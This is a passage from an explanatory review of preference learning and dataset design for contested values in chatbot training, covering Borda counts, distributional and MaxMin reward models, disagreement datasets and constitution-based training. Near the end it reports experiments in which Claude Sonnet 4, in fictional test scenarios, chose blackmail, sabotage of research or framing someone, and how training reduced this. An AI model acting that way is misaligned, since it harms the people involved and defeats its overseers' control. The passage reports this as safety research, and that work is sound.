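| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The long condolence beats each rival with 60% of the vote, but the one-line reply has the higher Borda count. It wins 40% of the time against the long condolence and every time against the bare deadline, for an average of 70% compared with the long condolence's 60%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same order, with scores of about 1.55 for the one-line reply, 1.24 for the long condolence and 0 for the bare deadline. Without the bare deadline in the data, the long condolence would have come first, so the unanimous vote for the one-line reply over the bare deadline reverses the ranking of the other pair, on which people disagree.

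The result here is a sensible compromise, but that isn't guaranteed, because the comparisons don't show how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when such differences are hidden, no method can always recover the ranking of replies by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. The ordinary method does recover it when people's differences are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. That condition fails for contested values, because some replies divide people much more than others.

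Labelers can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to like the one-line reply least, its Borda count would drop to 0.40 and their favourite would win with 0.60.

The theorem assumes that labelers compare every pair of replies equally often. Many preference datasets have only two replies per prompt, which makes the Borda count a majority vote. Anything beyond a majority vote then depends on which prompts the reward model treats as similar.

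### Scores with a spread

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which each reply gets a range of scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P = Φ((μ*A* − μ*B*) / √(σ*A*² + σ*B*²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. A wide spread means that people probably value the reply very differently. Comparing one pair of replies isn't enough to determine the spread. A 60–40 split implies that the gap divided by the combined spread is about 0.25, which fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons with other replies.

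They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some labelers were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. Differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in models trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% in models trained only on harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when the two kinds of label were mixed, so the method had detected that the labels followed different standards.

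The team then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. To score each reply cautiously, they used the bottom 1% of its range of scores instead of the average. The second version in the table replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a set of fixed scores.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
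|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the spread helped only when the team used it to compute a cautious score. With average scores, both new models chose the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did. The cautious score works here because a harmful reply looks good by one standard and terrible by the other. The test used reward models only, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

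The hidden difference was also between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people with different values. For the grieving user, a cautious score would favour whichever reply nobody strongly dislikes, which could be a tactful one or a bland one that nobody likes much.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort people into groups by their preferences and train a reward model for each group. They then look for the chatbot that does best by its least satisfied group:

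maximise, over possible chatbots, the minimum over groups of *F*(group)

*F* is the group's average score for the chatbot's replies, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose 80% of users would rate a long condolence 10 and a short one 7, while the other 20% would rate them 2 and 6. The long condolence has the higher average, 8.4 against 6.8, but this method selects the short one because its lowest rating is 6, compared with 2 for the long one.

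In one test, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. Ordinary training of GPT-2, a small model, produced very positive text without regard to conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on GPT-2 and on a larger model, Tulu2-7B. But the film test was fairly easy. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so a short, positive review could suit both. The grieving user's case is harder because a reply can't both open with a paragraph of sympathy and leave it out.

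The method also has to compare satisfaction across groups, but comparisons between replies don't provide a common scale. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change the choices it predicts, but could stop that group from counting as the worst off. The method also gives a group of 2% as much influence as one of 98%, which is reasonable if a reply insults the 2% but less so if they just dislike bullet points.

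### How well can models predict disagreement?

The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a recurring competition to predict how people will label texts. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe the third edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and they could predict the distribution of answers, each labeler's own answer, or both.

For yes-or-no questions, the organisers scored distributions by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares. If people split 60–40 and a model predicts 90–10, the error is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For ratings on a scale, they measured how many steps, on average, the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones, so predicting 4 when people said 5 is a smaller error than predicting 1. The table compares the best entry with a baseline that always gives the most common answer or distribution,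 and lower scores are better.

| Task | Distribution error, best | Distribution error, baseline | Individual error, best | Individual error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.75 steps | 1.17 steps | 16% of the scale | 24% of the scale |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.42 | 0.52 | 29% wrong | 32% wrong |
| Same meaning, rated −5 to 5 | 0.98 steps | 3.23 steps | 8% of the scale | 36% of the scale |

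For irony, the best system's predicted share of "yes" answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 26. Only one team predicted individual labelers' answers significantly better than the baseline. The irony data came from 506 labelers in nine languages, while the same four people judged every item in the task on meaning. Those four also explained their answers, and the best systems used the explanations. If that included explanations for the test items, the systems achieved the 8% partly by reading the answers instead of predicting them.

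The three leading systems all predicted each labeler's answers first, then combined the predictions into a distribution. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), did this by putting examples of each labeler's earlier answers in a language model's prompt, with no further training. For the winning team, such examples also helped far more than information about a labeler's age, gender or other background. Some smaller models did benefit from background information, especially nationality and ethnicity.

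Every labeler in the test had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore doesn't show how well these systems would predict a stranger's judgments, as a chatbot needs to do when a new user writes to it.

### What a distribution leaves open

A few labelers give an unreliable estimate of how opinion is distributed. If 60% of people prefer reply A, five random labelers will split three to two in its favour only 35% of the time. Most of them will choose B 32% of the time, and all five will agree 9% of the time. A model can average out some of this error over many similar items, but with one label per item, a soft label is just an ordinary label. Using language models in place of the missing labelers only partly solves this, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that their answers reproduce some patterns of human disagreement and miss others.

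Labelers' mistakes can make people look more divided than they are, and adding labelers doesn't separate those mistakes from differences in values. A model trained on soft labels learns to predict both. Plank lists telling them apart among the field's open problems. Aroyo and Welty dealt with this by discarding workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and with every other individual. This keeps a minority whose members agree with each other, but not someone who is alone in noticing a problem.

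Even a chatbot that knows exactly how users' preferences are split still has to decide what to do. If 60% of grieving users want condolences first and 40% want the deadline first, a chatbot that copied the split at random would use the wrong opening 48% of the time. Always starting with condolences would be wrong 40% of the time. To do better, the chatbot has to find out which opening each user wants, from their tone or by asking. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* makes the related point that scores like those in the shared task measure how well a model matches people's answers, not how good its decisions are. Where only one decision is possible, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue a single ruling but publish the dissenting opinions with it.

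All these methods also depend on the question labelers answered. When all five labelers base their overall comparison on the wrong deadline, the soft label matches the majority label, the five separate outputs are trained on the same label, and every possible jury is unanimous. None of the methods can then recover what the labelers thought about kindness.

Aroyo and Welty found a simple way to notice such a gap. In one of their experiments, workers could answer "other" if none of the 16 listed medical relations fitted a sentence, and "other" was the most popular choice. Nobody could have learned that the list was wrong for those sentences just from how workers divided over the 16 relations. Preference datasets could offer labelers a similar option, such as a box for anything that mattered to them but wasn't in the question, but somebody would have to read the answers and write better questions.

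## How can contested values be kept in the data or taught without labels?

To write a better question, a dataset builder first has to decide whose judgment to collect. The builder can ask labelers for their own opinion of a reply, or ask them to apply a rule that somebody else wrote. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these descriptive and prescriptive labeling. They argue that most builders never choose between the two, so their labels neither follow one standard nor give a clear picture of what people believe.

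### Opinions or rules?

To show the difference, they asked 60 people, in three groups of 20, to mark the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

| What the group received | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the tweet was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

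The short definition made no difference. People who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as the group that gave personal opinions, so they seem to have used their own judgment. A builder who adds a one-sentence definition of kindness to the task is therefore probably still collecting opinions. The detailed guidelines produced agreement, but as with any codebook, the 20 people who followed them may have kept very different views of what is hateful.

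Rules suit a company that has already settled its policy. If two labelers disagree, either one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, and the company can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. But writing rules takes expert knowledge, and someone has to choose which belief they express. Labelers also need time to learn the rules, which never cover every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long.

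Asking labelers for their own opinions suits a builder who wants to know how people's views differ. Low agreement between labelers (a low κ) is then no reason to reject the data, although some of the disagreement may still come from mistakes. The main drawback is the number of labelers needed, which Röttger and colleagues estimate at dozens or even hundreds per item for a representative picture.

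For the grieving user, a company could use both kinds of labeling in turn. A small survey would show how people divide over long and short condolences. The company could then publish a policy for labelers to apply to thousands of replies. Labelers could also record the guideline behind each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If the company later changes its rule on condolences, it can find the labels that depend on the old one.

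### Datasets that keep every answer

Several teams have published datasets that include each person's answers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had large groups judge whether chatbot replies were safe. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people from 75 countries rate replies in their own conversations. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had people rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains comparisons by people in five countries.

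| Dataset | What people judged | Labelers | People judging each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 | 60–70 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123, of whom the team kept 104 | 104 |
| PRISM | Replies in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 |
| PluriHarms | 150 requests | 100 | 100 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

With 104 answers per conversation, researchers can measure how divided people are. If 65% of people would call a reply unsafe, the share among five random labelers is typically off by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 among 104. Researchers can also draw random sets of five from the 104 to see how much a dataset with the usual number of labelers would miss. *SimBench* (2025) reuses DICES-990 to test how well language models simulate people's answers.

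Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 labelers for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither sign depends on what other labelers answered. (Someone who sincerely thinks that a chatbot's words are never unsafe would also fail the check, but that is probably a rare view of conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies.)

PRISM gives up repeated judgments of the same reply to get more variety. Participants chose their own topics, some of them deliberately controversial, and rated replies without guidelines on what counts as good. Paying them £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes cost roughly £16,000 in total. Only one person rated each conversation, so the data can't show whether two people would disagree about the same reply. The data does link each rating to a detailed profile of the participant, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026)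 uses it to study personalised training.

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Whether the chatbot reflected people's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. This is some evidence against legibility bias, because it suggests that people consider some of the qualities they label most consistently to be among the most important. But participants gave these ratings before talking to any of the chatbots, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply.

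In PluriHarms, the same people judged every request, so researchers can model individuals. When GPT-4.1 saw 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Few chatbot users will rate 100 requests to make predictions 5 points more accurate. Demographic and psychological traits don't seem to be a good substitute for a person's own ratings, since they explained only about 2% of the variation. Some raters contradicted themselves, and all of them were in the United States. They also judged requests, not replies, so the data can't show which of two refusals a rater would find kinder.

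With 15,000 judgments, a dataset can have 100 opinions on each of 150 items or one opinion on each of 15,000. A reward model would learn little about unfamiliar situations from 150 items, and single opinions wouldn't show which replies divide people. Community Alignment is a compromise in which labelers made a median of 67 comparisons each, and many of them judged the same prompts. It was expensive, with labelers paid $28 to $90 an hour.

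### Checking labelers against themselves

Asking labelers to judge the same item twice helps show whether a dispute is real, and it can also expose careless labelers without penalising unusual opinions. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues for this using the example of favourite ice cream flavours, where people may differ from each other but each person should give the same answer both times.

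Suppose three labelers read 20 pairs of condolence replies, one long and one short, and choose the kinder reply in each pair. Labeler 1 chooses the long one 18 times and Labeler 2 chooses it 3 times. Labeler 3 clicks at random. A week later, all three judge the same pairs again.

| | Repeats own answer | Agrees with Labeler 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 18 of 20 | |
| Labeler 2 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
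| Labeler 3 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

If most other labelers think like Labeler 1, a rule based on agreement would remove Labeler 2 before Labeler 3, who isn't reading the replies. A rule that requires labelers to repeat at least 16 of their 20 answers keeps Labelers 1 and 2 and removes Labeler 3.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how closely people agreed with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, when judging how similar two replies were. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. When the same person saw a pair again with the replies in reverse order, they gave exactly the same rating in 18 of 24 cases for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. With so few repeats the figures are rough, but they suggest that people had fairly settled views about meaning even though they disagreed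 with each other.

A fourth labeler who thinks "kinder" means "longer" would also pass this kind of check by repeating all 20 answers. Reversing the order catches someone who always clicks on the left, but not this mistake. To catch it, the builder would need a few test pairs with a clear answer, such as a long insult and a short condolence, or written reasons for some choices.

The way labelers are paid can make the problem worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses contracts that tie a labeler's pay to how often they give the same answer twice. Unlike pay for matching the majority, these contracts give labelers no reason to hide unpopular views. But they reward labelers who adopt a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply, because simple rules are easy to repeat.

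Repeated questions can also remove contested items if the builder uses them to filter individual answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, and 86–88% of the time when opinion was divided. So most people had a stable view even on the divisive cases. But a builder who asked each question twice and dropped every answer that changed would remove roughly a fifth of the answers on divisive cases and about 2% on the others. It is safer to judge each labeler by their consistency across all the repeated questions, and to give everyone the same mix of easy and difficult ones.

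Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, tried to check labelers' consistency without asking anyone to judge the same comment twice. They showed a language model ten of a person's judgments of whether comments were offensive, had it predict the rest, and removed people whose judgments it predicted poorly. At the setting they favoured, this kept about 70% of labelers in one dataset and 55% in another. They then used the remaining labels to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents found offensive. For Democrats, the F1 score was 0.70 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other, compared with 0.67 and 0.45 after a filter based on agreement with other labelers.

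The results are less impressive than they look, because the same model chose the labelers and made the final predictions. Removing people whose labels it predicts poorly should improve its accuracy, whether or not those people were careless. In one of the team's examples of inconsistency, a labeler found one comment against abortion bans offensive but not another. The comment marked offensive also called the protests ridiculous, so the labeler may have sympathised with the protesters. The filter also tended to keep more Democrats than other people. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency. Showing labelers the same comment again costs more, but the results are much easier to interpret.

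### Targets for each value

Keeping every careful labeler doesn't help if few items involve the value in question. A builder can prevent this by listing the intended values before collecting data and setting a minimum number of items for each. If the builder also uses an agreement filter, the minimum should apply to the items that remain after filtering. The filter in the earlier example kept 98% of accuracy pairs and 48% of respect pairs, so a builder who wants 400 of each would have to collect about 410 accuracy pairs and 830 respect pairs.

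The minimum should also cover difficult cases, or a builder could meet the target for respect with 400 obvious insults. PluriHarms shows how to plan for this. Li and colleagues generated 62,612 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and used an algorithm to choose 150. They reserved 64% of the places for the middle three of 11 levels of harm and 2% for the two extremes. They also aimed for an even spread across 39 categories of values, such as privacy and public welfare. People disagreed more about requests at the middle and upper levels. However, a language model decided which values each request involved, so the spread may be less even than intended if the model misjudged them.

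The candidate replies matter as much as the prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, no labeler can choose a religious one, and the dataset won't show that anyone wanted it.

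The team tested this with everyday prompts and 21 language models. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies from one model included at least one that leaned towards traditional values. When the researchers asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values. Models trained on ordinary candidate replies did hardly better than chance against the originals, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same AI judge labeled the training data and scored the results, so the models may have learned what that judge labels as traditional. Still, changing one instruction takes very little effort, and later methods of handling disagreement can't replace it.

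Somebody has to choose the list of values, and a list limited to principles with broad public consensus would leave out some contested ones. Sorting items by value also takes work, and people will disagree about where items belong. Letting an item count towards several values avoids some of these disagreements.

### What a dataset paper could disclose

Overall figures for agreement and removal can hide large differences between values, which a short table would show. The figures here are invented and describe a dataset in which five people judge each pair and each pair concerns one value.

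| Value | Pairs collected | Agreement (α) | Same answer when repeated | Removed for errors | Removed for disagreement | Pairs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3,000 | 0.78 | 95% | 90 | 60 | 2,850 |
| Following instructions | 2,000 | 0.70 | 92% | 60 | 100 | 1,840 |
| Care | 1,000 | 0.31 | 88% | 30 | 420 | 550 |
| Dignity | 600 | 0.35 | 89% | 20 | 230 | 350 |
| Fairness | 400 | 0.22 | 86% | 10 | 210 | 180 |

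The filter removed 15% of all pairs because labelers disagreed on them, but the table shows that it removed 2% of the pairs about accuracy and more than half of those about fairness. Reporting only the total would hide this difference. Labelers usually gave the same answers about fairness when asked again, so much of the disagreement was probably not due to carelessness.

The table should come with notes on whether labelers gave opinions or applied rules, how the builders recruited them, and whether the individual answers are available. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) already provides a field for labelers' demographics, with DICES as an example, so some of this information could be recorded in a form that software can search. If the builders kept their raw data, the main extra work is sorting the pairs by value. Sorting a random sample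 would be enough to estimate the percentages.

### Teaching principles and reasons

Developers can also teach a value by writing it down and training a model on the text. In January 2026, Anthropic released an updated constitution for its chatbot Claude. Axios (2026) reports in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* that the company wants Claude to reason about values in situations nobody anticipated, as well as follow rules.

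*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with this approach at Anthropic. The researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful choices |
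|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of Claude behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more. Training on advice to users worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test, although in the advice conversations the user, rather than the model, had to make the choice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for bad behaviour.

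In separate experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

People did not have to compare replies to make these examples. Claude wrote the advice, then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of 1%. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing examples with the preference model they used for RLHF, and this worked even worse than the method that left the rate at 15%. They suspect that the preference model poorly captured how Claude should behave in such scenarios. If so, the model learned something from written reasons that its ordinary preference training had missed.

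But almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the experiments show only that a developer can teach a widely shared value without labeling each reply. That is promising for diffuse values that labelers struggle to see in a single exchange, but it leaves open what such training does for a contested value. For example, a model could learn from stories that kindness matters and still not know whether to begin a reply with the condolences or the deadline.

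It is also unclear how far the lessons carry over to new situations. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on the broader check, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even the broader check covers a limited set of failures. A developer who teaches care through stories should therefore test for it in ordinary conversations with users, including long ones, as well as in new stories.

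### Who decides between principles?

Written principles can still conflict with each other. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, and had GPT-4o decide which of two replies fitted each one better. The pairs of replies came from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. In 15–20% of the pairs, GPT-4o picked different replies for at least two principles, so anyone choosing between those replies was also choosing between principles.

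When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF labelers tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom favoured being helpful, though they didn't favour any principle every time. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how strongly the labelers and each model favoured them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered about 36% of pairs of principles differently from the labelers, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%. Two random rankings would differ on about half. So giving several models the same constitution doesn't ensure that they will apply it the same way.

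In other pairs, at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other. The labelers still chose the unfavoured reply in 29% of these pairs in HH-RLHF and 14–20% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The labelers had never seen this list of principles, and GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured. Some labelers may have noticed something the list left out.

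Developers can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the principles, but a fixed ranking sometimes gives absurd results. If accuracy always comes before compassion, a chatbot should correct a grieving user's spelling. Leaving conflicts to chance is no better. An earlier version of Anthropic's method picked one principle at random for the model to apply at a time, so chance could decide which of two conflicting principles shaped an example.

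In the later method, Claude makes many small decisions about which principle matters more as it revises each reply to fit the constitution. Those decisions go into the training data, where few people will see them. A developer could collect a few hundred replies in which principles conflict, such as replies to grieving users, and ask people with different views whether they accept the balance Claude struck. This would bring labelers back, but they would be judging a policy the developer can still change.
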